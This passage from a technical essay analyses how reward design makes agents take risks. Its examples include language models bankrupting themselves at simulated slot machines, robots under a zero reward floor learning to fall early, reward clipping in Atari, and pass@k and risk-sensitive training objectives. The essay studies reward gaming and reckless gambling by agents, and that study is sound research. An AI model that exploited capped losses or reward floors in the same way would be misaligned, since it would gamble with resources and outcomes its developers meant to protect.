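The remaining fix is to add a bonus to the safe action. When the agent has $1 in the last round of the coin game, a bonus above $3.50 makes the sure dollar better than the flip. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus always works if the safe and risky actions have no outcomes in common. The bonus can depend on the budget, so a developer can offer it only to an agent that is nearly broke and leave richer agents free to take good risks.

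The proof assumes that the developer sees outcomes but not actions, which makes the assistant hard to correct. A bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral reaction stops the assistant from giving the extreme answer on the last turn, but it then asks a vague question instead of giving the moderate answer, which was the best of the three. To favour the moderate answer, the developer would have to give a score above zero when the user is dissatisfied, because that is the only outcome the extreme answer can't produce. A developer who can recognise a moderate answer directly can avoid this by rewarding the answer itself.

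#### A reward with no floor

Some rewards fall without limit as the budget approaches zero. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had language models bet on a simulated season of English football, with the reward for each day of matches equal to

log(new bankroll / old bankroll).

If an agent's reward is the natural logarithm of its bankroll, halving the bankroll lowers the reward by about 0.69 whether the agent has £100,000 or £100, and losing everything lowers it infinitely. An agent that maximises this reward stakes only part of its money, even on favourable bets. By a formula the engineer John Kelly worked out in 1956, it would stake 10% of its bankroll on an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning. An agent maximising average wealth would stake all of it.

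The logarithm doesn't work well if the agent can end up in debt, because a negative bankroll has no logarithm. It also makes the agent refuse any gamble that could lose its whole bankroll, however good the odds. In the football test, the models could stake only what they had, so neither problem arose.

Every model Grady and colleagues tested nevertheless lost money on average, and several went broke. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit. The rules required at least one bet on each day of matches, but a penny was enough, so a model could have kept almost all its money by barely playing. Grady and colleagues blame the losses on models adapting poorly and not allowing enough for errors in their own estimates. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made a profit hard to achieve but didn't force any model to go broke, so agents can evidently gamble away their budgets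 even when the score discourages it.

### Models at the slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, studied such losses more closely by giving six models $100 each and a slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid three times the stake if it won, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average. A game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose a stake from $5 to $100. The researchers used 32 versions of the prompt and ran 1,600 games per model under each betting rule.

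In a second task, the models chose each round whether to leave with their money or make one of three investments. All three were designed to lose 10% on average, but the spread of possible outcomes differed. Some prompts included an instruction for the model to set its own target balance. The table gives the share of games that ended in bankruptcy.

| Model | Slot machine, $10 bets | Slot machine, own stakes | Investments, no goal | Investments, own goal |
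|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Across the six models, adding a goal to the prompt raised the bankruptcy rate in the investment task from about 19% to about 36%, though the rate hardly changed for the two smallest models. With a goal, the models also chose the investment with the widest spread more often, 38–42% of the time compared with 26–32% without one.

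The slot-machine comparison combines larger stakes with the freedom to choose them, so Lee and colleagues tested the two separately with Llama. When the experimenters fixed the stake at $70, Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games, mostly because it stopped after its first loss or never bet at all. When it chose one stake at the start and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5%. When it could choose a new stake each round, still with a maximum of $70, it went bankrupt in 85%. Its average bet was only $31, but it kept betting after losses.

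The models did not have limited liability. They could bet only what they had, so no loss was capped and nobody else was left with a debt. Staying in the game had no value either, because every further bet lost money on average. An agent maximising its final balance would have stopped immediately with $100.

A goal might supply another kind of incentive by acting as a pass mark. A model with $100 and a target of $200 will miss the target if it stops, but a single $50 bet reaches it 30% of the time. One result from the investment task supports this reading, since an instruction to maximise reward, with no target, did not change the bankruptcy rate. But an agent that cared only about passing would stop once it reached its target, and these models raised theirs during play in 25–37% of games with a goal prompt, counting only goals they stated outright. The four commercial models did so more often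 with a goal prompt than without one, even when Lee and colleagues counted only increases made after the balance had reached the old target.

Much of the gambling may simply come from failing to work out that the game is a bad bet. In a further test with a $70 limit, the experimenters told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping immediately was best. In games where the models freely chose their stakes, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to zero for Gemma. Llama's fell only from 82% to 47%, so ignorance of the odds can't fully explain its gambling. All six models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones may recognize a bad bet without being told.

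### Gambling to get back to even

People who are losing often gamble more. The usual explanation is prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which does not depend on capped losses or missing information. It holds that people judge a result as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as the money they started with. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the theory in the standard way: losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, and people avoid risk when they are ahead and seek it when they are behind.

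The second part follows from the shape of the curve. Suppose a loss feels as bad as the square root of its size, so a gambler who is $100 down feels a loss of 10. If a coin flip would either cancel the loss or double it, the average felt loss is half the square root of 200, or about 7.1. That is less than 10, so the gambler flips. This motive differs from the one in the coin game because the gambler will pay every dollar of any further loss.

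If language models had learned to chase losses from human writing, that would explain the slot-machine results better than limited liability does. Lee and colleagues found that after a single loss, models choosing their own stakes raised the share of their balance they bet by an average of 58%. When bets were fixed at $10, the share rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk. In five of the six cases, models also wrote about recovering their losses more often when they could choose the stake.

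Other experiments give prospect theory less support. People chase a loss while the account is still open but bet less once the loss is settled. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. Across more than 50,000 responses, settled losses led the models to bet more, the opposite of what people do. Large open losses also raised their bets, but small ones lowered them. One model, Gemma 3 4B, had an internal signal of whether a loss was open or settled, but strengthening or reversing that signal did not reliably change its bets.

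Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between pairs of gambles. The leading reasoning models behaved much like a program that always picks the higher average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Wording the same choice as a gain or a loss hardly affected their answers. Conversational models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations below 0.5 and reacted strongly both to that wording and to the order of the options. Their sensitivity to losses may therefore be part of a general sensitivity to how a question is put. None of the leading models closely resembled the human participants.

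Prospect theory therefore probably doesn't explain the behaviour of the reasoning models that flipped the coin, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models Ge and colleagues class as near-maximisers. It could still explain the behaviour of the models at the slot machine, where an incentive from capped losses can be ruled out. Among the open models that Ge and colleagues compared in pairs, the near-maximisers differed from the other group mainly in having been trained in mathematical reasoning. If that holds generally, such training may stop a model from chasing losses but also make it better at spotting a cap on losses that it can exploit.

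### The same loss with and without the cap

A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. An agent has $1 and one round left, and chooses between the sure dollar and the $10 flip. If it loses the flip, it can pay only $1 of the $10. In one version the unpaid $9 is forgiven, and in the other it is subtracted from the agent's score. The experimenter also varies whether the agent started with $1 or started with $11 and just lost $10, in which case winning the flip would bring it back to even.

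The table shows what each kind of agent would do. The agent with a reference point measures gains and losses from the money it started with, values each at the square root of its size, and counts losses double.

| History | Unpaid $9 disappears | Unpaid $9 comes off the score |
|---|---|---|
| Started with $1 | Reward maximiser flips; reference-point agent takes the dollar | Both take the dollar |
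| Fell from $11 to $1 | Both flip | Reward maximiser takes the dollar; reference-point agent flips |

The explanations predict different choices in the top-left and bottom-right cells. An agent that follows the incentive changes its choice when the debt rule changes, regardless of its history. An agent trying to get back to even responds to its history instead of the debt rule. Real agents could do some of both, in which case the size of each effect would be informative. The slot-machine experiments don't allow this comparison because they charged all losses in full.

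Asking existing models to play the game would show whether they respond to a cap described to them. To find out whether a capped reward teaches an agent to gamble, researchers would need to train two copies of one agent on the same game, charging only one of them for the unpaid $9. Both copies would then play a new game in which the debt counts in full. If the copy trained under the cap still flipped more often than the other, it would have learned a habit of gambling that persists without the cap.

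## Robots and game players with clipped rewards

Developers sometimes cap an agent's losses because training goes better that way. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once, and it learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Their published training code, legged_gym, has a setting called "only_positive_rewards". According to the documentation of LeggedGym-Ex, a framework based on legged_gym, the code adds up the robot's reward terms at each time step and replaces a negative total with zero. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* page lists the setting as on by default. The robot makes fifty decisions a second, and the code applies the zero minimum to each one separately.

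### Falling over to stop the losses

In legged_gym, the robot earns points for moving and turning at the commanded speeds. It loses points for bouncing, tilting, jerky movement, effort and collisions. If its body hits the ground, the episode ends, but none of the nine reward terms subtracts points for the crash.

An untrained robot flails and usually loses more points than it earns. Suppose it loses a net one point per step. It loses 1,000 points if it stays up for all 1,000 steps of an episode, but only 10 if it throws itself to the ground after ten steps. Training then teaches it to fall over as fast as possible. The robot is trading a certain large loss for a certain small one, which isn't a gamble, and it would do the same if nothing in the simulator were random.

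The floor keeps the reward for each step from going below zero, so staying up never scores worse than falling. This is probably why the setting exists, though LeggedGym-Ex's documentation doesn't give a reason. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) uses positive rewards for a similar purpose. Its episodes end when the robot leaves a permitted range of movement, so a robot that earns a reward at every step earns more by staying within the range longer.

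The floor also stops the reward from reflecting how bad a bad step is. The weights Rudin and colleagues list give 1.5 units per second for perfect tracking of both commands and subtract 4v² per second for vertical movement at v metres per second. Leaving the other terms aside, the total reaches zero at about 0.61 metres per second, the speed of a body that has fallen about 2 centimetres. With the floor on, bouncing faster than that doesn't reduce the robot's reward any further.

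### A leap that pays only with the floor

Suppose a robot can take a safe step worth 1 point or attempt a leap. The leap is equally likely to land well and earn 3 points or land badly and lose 5, so it averages −1 and the robot should take the safe step. If the reward can't go below zero, a bad landing scores 0 instead of −5, so the leap averages 1.5 and beats the safe step.

If a bad landing ends the episode, the leap is worth 1.5 + V/2 and the safe step 1 + V, where V is the robot's continuation value. The leap is then the better choice only when V is below 1, and a robot that walks well has a V far above that. LeggedGym-Ex discounts future reward by 1% per step, so a robot that will get 1 point on every later step has a V of about 99.

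Often, though, a bad landing doesn't end the episode. A robot that stumbles, strains a motor and walks on can still earn all its later reward, so with the floor in place leaping is the better choice at any value of V. If only some bad landings end the episode, the robot with 99 points ahead of it should still leap when fewer than about 1% of them do. A robot on ground so difficult that it rarely earns anything loses little future reward even if it falls.

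An approaching time limit could also make a robot reckless, as it does the nearly broke agent in the coin game, but Rudin and colleagues' training method removes that incentive. The robot can't observe how much time is left, and when time runs out the training program credits it with the reward it could have expected by continuing. They added this credit to make the program's predictions more accurate, and it raised total reward by roughly 10–20%.

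Because the floor applies to each step, it can favour rough movement that concentrates penalties in one step, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a robot earns 1 point on each of ten steps before penalties. With a smooth landing, it loses half a point on every step and scores 5. A hard landing brings a single penalty of 8 points, so it would score 2 without the floor. The floor raises the reward for that step from −7 to 0, so the hard landing scores 9.

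### What trained robots do

No published experiment appears to have trained the same robot with and without the reward floor and compared the risks it took. The arithmetic shows an incentive to take risks, but it is unknown whether walking robots have learned to act on it.

Changes to other parts of the reward can greatly affect how often a robot falls. *Gait in Eight* (2025), a study of robots trained directly on hardware, found that adding penalty terms to a reward for tracking speed halved the number of falls during training at the same target speed. A floor of zero on the reward could weaken such penalties, since they have no effect on a step whose total is already negative.

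In *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026), a four-legged robot pushes objects to a target. When the experimenters removed a reward for positive velocity, falls rose about tenfold and the success rate dropped to 20.7%. The robot had learned to push with its side, and it toppled once the object no longer held it up. It also moved faster and more aggressively towards the end of an episode, which might be a form of gambling, but its unstable posture explains the falls at least as well.

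Some robots are too cautious instead. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a robot trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tends to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. Its reward penalises behaviour that leads to a fall, and the episode ends if its torso touches anything. The robot can lose much more by trying to cross than by standing still, so it stops, as the leap calculation predicts for a large V.

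A robot penalized on every step can also respond by delaying. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a robot that gets its main reward for being at a target when the episode ends and is penalized throughout, more heavily while it walks. Training discounts later penalties, so the robot does best by waiting and then hurrying. Like falling early, this behavior results from the timing of the penalties, not from a preference for uncertain results.

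### Atari scores clipped at both ends

DeepMind's Atari agents of 2013–2015 learned to play many video games, some of which award single points and others thousands. The developers clipped each reward to between −1 and +1 so that the same training settings would work for every game. RLlib, a widely used training library, has a similar option that keeps only the sign of each reward, according to a reply in the forum thread *PPO.train incorrect result*.

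Clipping rewards to between −1 and +1 can make an agent take more risks or fewer, depending on whether the large numbers are losses or gains. Suppose an action wins 1 point 60% of the time and otherwise loses 1,000. It loses about 399 points on average, but its average clipped reward is +0.2, so an agent would choose it over doing nothing. If an action instead has a 1% chance of winning 4,000 points and otherwise loses 1, it gains about 39 points on average, but its average clipped reward is −0.98, so the agent would do nothing.

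The Atari game *Pitfall* resembles the second example. Its 255 rooms contain only 32 treasures, worth 2,000 to 5,000 points each, and many actions lose a few points. After clipping, a one-point loss cancels out a treasure. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

Go-Explore works in two phases. It first explores a version of the game without randomness, storing promising positions and returning to them to try random moves. It then trains a neural network to match the best routes in a version with randomness. The network starts practising near the end of a route, and its starting point moves earlier in the route as it succeeds.

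Ecoffet and colleagues made two changes to the second phase for *Pitfall*. They multiplied rewards by 0.001 instead of clipping them, so a treasure became worth 2 to 5 and a one-point loss became a loss of 0.001. They also corrected a rule for stopping slow attempts early, which ended an attempt if its score was lower than the stored route's score 50 steps earlier. If the stored route lost a point at step 20, the rule would end an attempt that copied it exactly, because it compared the attempt's score after the loss with the route's score from before it. The corrected rule allowed a deficit of up to 250 points.

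The trained networks averaged 59,494 points over ten runs, compared with 47,821 for a human expert. The only earlier agents to score above zero had learned from human demonstrations or played without randomness. Ecoffet and colleagues write that clipping had made learning "nearly impossible", but the new reward can't be credited with the whole score. Their comparison also includes Pop-Art, which rescales rewards automatically and scored −3. Go-Explore needed its exploration phase to find any treasure, and that phase found none until the experimenters gave it the character's position and room number.

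*Pitfall* is therefore good evidence that clipping can make an agent too cautious, but not direct evidence about the long shots that clipping favours when losses are large. Scaling fixes both errors because it preserves the ratio between gains and losses. But developers then have to choose a scaling factor to suit each game, which clipping was supposed to avoid. A factor of 0.001 suits *Pitfall*, but a game that awards single points needs a different one.

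Go-Explore can also favour long shots for a reason unrelated to clipping. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an agent that must cross a busy highway, either on foot or by a safe but longer bridge. If the traffic has no randomness, some sequence of moves gets across on foot every time, and the first phase keeps that sequence because it is shorter. The second phase then tries to train a network to repeat the crossing, which no policy could do reliably when traffic varies randomly. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training on more of the stored routes, some of which would use the bridge.

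### Changing the floor or charging for the fall

Robot developers can prevent early falling in several ways without making the leap worthwhile. The table shows how some of them apply to the leap example, assuming that a bad landing doesn't end the episode.

| Reward rule | Leap | Safe step |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | −1 | 1 |
| Floor at 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Floor at −50 | −1 | 1 |
| Bonus of 5 on every step, then floor at 0 | 4 | 6 |
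| Floor at 0, then a charge of 5 for a bad landing | −1 | 1 |

A lower floor affects only extreme steps. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) limits each step's reward to between −50 and +50. It multiplies the sum of the reward terms by 0.02 before applying the limit, so the sum must reach −2,500 to hit the floor. The weight on forward progress is only 8, so ordinary bad steps should still receive their full penalty. The floor also doesn't solve the problem of robots falling early to end the episode, since most negative totals remain negative.

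A constant bonus directly discourages early falling. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) adds one so that the robot gets positive rewards from the start of training, which helps it learn. The bonus adds the same amount to the rewards for the leap and the safe step, so it doesn't change which is better. But it makes each additional second of survival more valuable, and a large bonus can reward a robot for doing little besides surviving.

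*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) found a distortion of this kind in a simulated two-legged walker that earned 300 points for covering the whole course and lost 100 for a fall. A standard training method added a small bonus for varied actions, and the walker learned to collect the bonus instead of making progress. It recovered slowly, even after the bonus had almost vanished. Shifting the bonus to average zero let the walker drop the habit quickly, but the shifted bonus still hurt performance on a harder course.

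Other developers scale the terms so that few of them can be negative. In *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (2024), a robot moving at one metre per second earns about 1 point per step if everything else is right, and a fall stops the reward. Most terms there use an exponential curve, as the tracking terms in legged_gym do. In legged_gym, a speed error of e metres per second earns

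exp(−e²/0.25).

This curve flattens out for large errors, so it acts as a soft floor. A guaranteed error of 0.75 earns 0.11, while an even chance of no error or an error of 1.5 earns 0.50 on average, almost five times as much for the same average error. Below an error of about 0.35, the curve bends the other way and favours the steadier choice. A badly performing robot can therefore still have a reason to gamble after a developer removes the explicit floor.

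#### Penalties for crashes

A crash penalty works only if the reward floor doesn't cancel it. According to LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py* page, the code adds the penalty for ending an episode after it applies the floor, so the floor doesn't reduce the penalty. But the penalty is zero by default, so a robot that falls loses only the rewards it could have earned later.

Other projects set a high penalty for failure. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* page reproduces the settings for a humanoid robot in Isaac Lab, another training framework. Ending an episode early has a weight of −200, against 1 for tracking the commanded speed, so a fall cancels the reward from 200 steps of perfect tracking. *Agile But Safe* (2024) subtracts 100 when a fast-running robot has an undesired collision, alongside task rewards weighted from 10 to 60. It also penalizes stalling, which discourages the robot from avoiding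 collisions by waiting.

In the leap example, any penalty above 1 point makes the safe step better, but only a penalty of 5 matches the real loss. *Robot Crash Course* trains robots to fall softly, using a penalty that varies from fall to fall. It penalises the force of each impact and gives fragile parts more weight, so landing on an expensive sensor could be penalised more than landing on a padded leg. If the floor did not limit such a penalty, training would push a robot to avoid the worst falls as well as the most frequent ones.

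#### Limits as constraints

Developers can also take safety limits out of the reward sum. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) treats falling as a constraint and requires the probability of a fall to be zero, so extra speed can't make up for falling.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, turn constraints into partial terminations. When the robot exceeds a limit, the method reduces all its rewards from that moment on by a fraction

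δ = p × min(c/c_max, 1),

where c is the size of the violation, c_max is a running average of the largest recent ones, and p is the most that this limit can take away. If it breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ applies. For most limits p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, and for dangerous contacts it is 1. With p at 0.25, a violation half as large as c_max costs the robot an eighth of its future reward. A worse violation costs more, unlike an ordinary termination, which always takes everything.

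The method assumes that rewards are never negative. Violations shrink the robot's rewards, so if those rewards were negative, the robot would gain by breaking its limits, just as it gains by falling early. A violation can never take away more than the robot's remaining reward.

In simulation on flat ground, the robot earned an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded its motors' torque limit 0.5% of the time. A robot trained with a rival method for handling constraints earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. When any violation ended all future reward, the robot earned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks at least one of its more than 60 limits and so never gets any reward to learn from.

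Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested two versions on a real robot crossing stairs, a slope and a high platform, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. The version rewarded for following speed commands succeeded 79.4% of the time and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. It often would not climb stairs sideways, and succeeded in only 42.5% of those attempts. The other version also treated failure to follow the command as a violation, so standing still reduced its future reward. It climbed the sideways stairs in 85% of attempts and succeeded 90.6% of the time overall, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that it explored unsafe behaviour more readily. Which version is better depends on how bad a strained motor is compared with a failed climb, so a developer who uses constraints still has to judge how serious the damage is.

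A safety filter is a separate program that overrides an agent's unsafe actions, so it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned to pursue. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), agents with the filter running broke no constraints in final tests. Agents trained without the filter earned less reward once the experimenters switched it on, while those trained with it did as well or better. Removing the filter after training removes the safety guarantee, even if the agent was penalized during training each time the filter corrected it.

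## Training a model for the best of several attempts

Sometimes a developer wants an agent's results to vary. If a program can check proofs, a mathematician can ask a model for a hundred attempts and keep one that works. A model that succeeds five times and fails 95 times may then be more useful than one that produces a hundred near misses. Several research groups have designed their training to make models seek variance, instead of getting it as a side effect.

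### One task and many tasks

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training on pass@k gives each task a weight equal to the slope of this curve,

k(1 − p)^(k−1),

which is how fast pass@k rises as p rises. For k = 10, the weight is about 3.9 at p = 0.1 but only 0.02 at p = 0.5. Ten attempts at a task the model solves half the time almost never all fail, so there is little left to gain.

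On a single task, this training favours the same policy as an ordinary pass/fail reward. Pass@k always rises with p, so the policy most likely to pass on a single attempt is also the most likely to pass at least once in ten attempts. An agent would still choose a reckless action that passes 6% of the time over a careful one that passes 5%, but it has no more reason to do so than under the ordinary reward.

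The two objectives can favour different models when one model has to handle many tasks. Suppose training could produce either of two models. The first solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so its average success rate is 50% with one attempt and 83% with ten. The second solves every task 30% of the time, so its success rate is 30% with one attempt and 97% with ten. Pass@10 favours the second model because that model does better on the tasks the first one usually fails.

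Pass@k also rewards variety when a model can't tell which approach a problem needs. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options, where the first works 75% of the time and the second works the other 25%. An agent with one attempt should always pick the first. If it gets two attempts at the same problem, picking the first option twice doesn't help, because the same option works both times. When it chooses independently on each attempt, it does best by picking the first option 75% of the time. This raises its chance of at least one success from 75% to 81%, but lowers its chance of success on any single attempt to 62.5%.

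### How GRPO weights rare successes

Ordinary GRPO already gives rare successes extra weight. By the formula in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, it scores an attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a share p of the attempts pass, the average is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so each success scores

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p).

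A success scores 3 when the pass rate p is 0.1 and 0.33 when p is 0.9. It would score about 4.4 for the agent whose database rebuild passes 5% of the time.

GRPO also gives rare failures extra weight, so it isn't equivalent to pass@k training. Each failure scores −√(p/(1 − p)), or −3 at p = 0.9. A task's total weight, counting both successes and failures, is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the same at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. The table compares the weights, but only the ratios within a column matter, since a developer can rescale a whole column by changing the size of the training steps.

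| Chance of success per attempt | Average reward | Pass@10 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | almost 0 | 3.3 |

GRPO therefore continues to train the model on easy tasks, which pass@10 training gives little weight. Within one task, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update but not which attempts it favours, so it adds no incentive to take long shots.

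### Paying for spread

With a graded reward, aiming for the best attempt directly rewards spread in the results, as the best-of-n formula showed. In another example from Nishimori and colleagues, one option always gives a reward of 2, and another gives either a prize or nothing and averages 1. If the prize is 10, an agent with two attempts does best by choosing the worse option 31% of the time. The better of its two results then averages 2.25 instead of 2, while a single attempt averages 1.69. If the prize is 2 or less, the agent should never choose the worse option, even though it still averages 1.

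A smoother way to favour high results is to maximise

(1/b) log E[exp(bR)],

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and b sets how strongly high rewards count. For small b, E[exp(bR)] is roughly 1 + bE[R] + b²E[R²]/2. Taking the logarithm and dividing by b leaves approximately

m + (b/2)s²,

the average plus b/2 times the variance. The result is exact for a bell curve. At b = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as b grows the objective approaches the highest reward the policy can reach. Take the sound action with average 1 and spread 1, and the wild one with average 0 and spread 3. They tie at b = 0.25, and above that the wild one scores higher.

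Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used this objective to look for record-breaking solutions to individual problems. They leave out the factor 1/b, which doesn't affect which policy is best for a given b. Their method trains a language model on one problem while the model is trying to solve it, and only the best solution counts. To show why this objective is needed, they give the example of a program whose record running time is 2,000 microseconds. Reaching 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but an ordinary reward based on speed would be barely higher for 1,900 than for 2,000.

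A single value of b was hard to choose because a large b made training unstable early on, and a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements had become tiny. The method therefore sets b separately for each group of 64 attempts. It gives every attempt a weight proportional to exp(bR) and raises b until the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the weights are from equal, reaches ln 2. Sharing all the weight equally among half of the attempts would give the same divergence. As a result, b stays small when one attempt is far ahead, which keeps that attempt from dominating the update, and becomes large when all the rewards are close together.

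The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, made 25,600 attempts per problem, at a cost of around $500 for a typical run. It set records in several fields:

| Problem | Previous best by people | Previous best by AI | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| GPU program on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | – | 1,161 |
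| AtCoder programming contest, score | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

It fell short of the record on another mathematical inequality and did not clearly beat the best human entry in a second GPU contest.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested what the objective contributed by changing one part of the method at a time on the GPU problem. The full method produced a program that ran in 1,203 microseconds on their own test system. The best program took 1,484 microseconds with b fixed at 2 and 1,986 with training on average reward, which was only slightly better than the 2,061 with no training. The objective therefore seems to matter a good deal. But the method also restarts from its best earlier solutions, and without that the time rose to 5,274 microseconds. They report no repeats of these runs and say that more tuning might have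 helped the weaker versions.

### Milder versions for everyday training

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, used the same objective in GRPO, with b fixed at 2, to train models on mathematics with a pass/fail reward. Under that reward the objective depends only on p, so, like pass@k, it can only shift effort between tasks. The shift is mild, with a task's weight being 1.9 at p = 0.1, 0.8 at p = 0.5 and 0.5 at p = 0.9. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with 32, averaged over six test sets.

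| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-sensitive GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

The new method improves results with 32 attempts by 3 to 5 percentage points, with almost no loss on single attempts. However, five of the six test sets have only 30 or 40 problems. The GRPO baseline also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so these results don't show how the new method compares with the original GRPO.

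Nishimori and colleagues applied their objective, ReMax, to video games. A player usually can't return to the same moment to try another move, so their method uses the agent's own estimates of how good each move is to calculate the expected value of the best of m imaginary tries. If one move is worth 1 and every other move is worth 0, and the agent picks the good move with probability p, this value is 1 − (1 − p)^m, the pass@k formula with m in place of k. In ReMax, m doesn't have to be a whole number, and the best results on four small Atari-like games came with m between 1.2 and 1.4. Larger values kept the agent's play more random for longer and lowered its scores.

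On Craftax, a much larger game, ReMax with m = 1.2 reached 11.9% of the maximum score. The standard method, PPO, reached 9.3% by itself and between 11.7% and 11.9% with a bonus for random play. ReMax matched PPO's best score without needing the bonus.

ReMax is designed to reward a different kind of spread from the one the objective with b rewards. Its definition counts each move at its estimated average value, so a gamble with known odds gets no extra credit for being risky. The agent gains by trying moves whose value it doesn't yet know. The working version applies this less strictly, because it compares the return from an actual episode with the estimates and counts only the improvement. A lucky episode can therefore still raise a move's score by more than an unlucky one lowers it.

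### Why pass/fail training narrows a model's answers

GRPO often makes models less varied, even though it gives rare successes so much weight. After GRPO training, Jiang and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B solved 11.8% of problems with one attempt, up from 9.9%, but 21.0% with 32 attempts, down from 27.9%. The model had become better at problems it could already solve but had stopped solving some that it used to solve occasionally.

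*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this loss of variety to the reward. Under a pass/fail rule, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a thousand different correct answers, so infinitely many policies earn the maximum reward. A penalty for moving away from the original model can break the tie. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the original model with its wrong answers removed. If the original model gave three correct answers 20%, 10% and 10% of the time, the new one would give them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time.

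Training can also lose good answers before it reaches any maximum, even with graded rewards. Jiang and colleagues prove that an ordinary update can make the best action less likely if another action is better than average. Suppose a model takes an action worth 0.6 on 90% of attempts, a useless one on 9%, and the best one, worth 1, on 1%. The average reward is 0.55. Both good actions beat this average, but the common one gets most of the reinforcement because the model tries it so often. After one update of a standard size, the best action is about 3% less likely than before. With b = 4, the same update makes it slightly more likely. In their simulation with 100 actions, policies with b of 4 or more escaped a similar trap, but the ordinary policy did not.

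Seeking the maximum can also reduce variety by concentrating training on whichever approach is currently ahead. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) ran Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method with a smaller model on four mathematical problems and sorted the correct solutions into families. Variety fell to 0.65 bits, equivalent to about 1.6 equally common families. Adding a bonus for exploring where copies of the model disagreed kept variety at 1.42 bits, or about 2.7 families, and improved the best result on three of the four problems.

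In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a bonus for steps that a second network predicted poorly. Adding the bonus improved average results over three runs on five of six mathematical problems. The programs also differed more from one another, although programs can look different and still use the same idea.

A model can take the same approach on every attempt and still take risks. A coding agent that always rebuilds the database may end up with a working fix on one attempt and lost records on another. Variety doesn't imply risk either, since a model that picks at random from fifty proofs it knows of a theorem gets the same result every time. Pass/fail training pushes a model toward whatever passes most often, whether that is a safe method or a gamble, so a loss of variety isn't evidence that the model has become more cautious.

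### Replacing a grade with a threshold

Much of the difference between these objectives depends on whether the reward is graded. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment that isolates this effect, in which models draw a box around an object in a photograph. The graded reward is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Some models were trained on the overlap itself and others on whether it exceeded 0.5 or 0.75.

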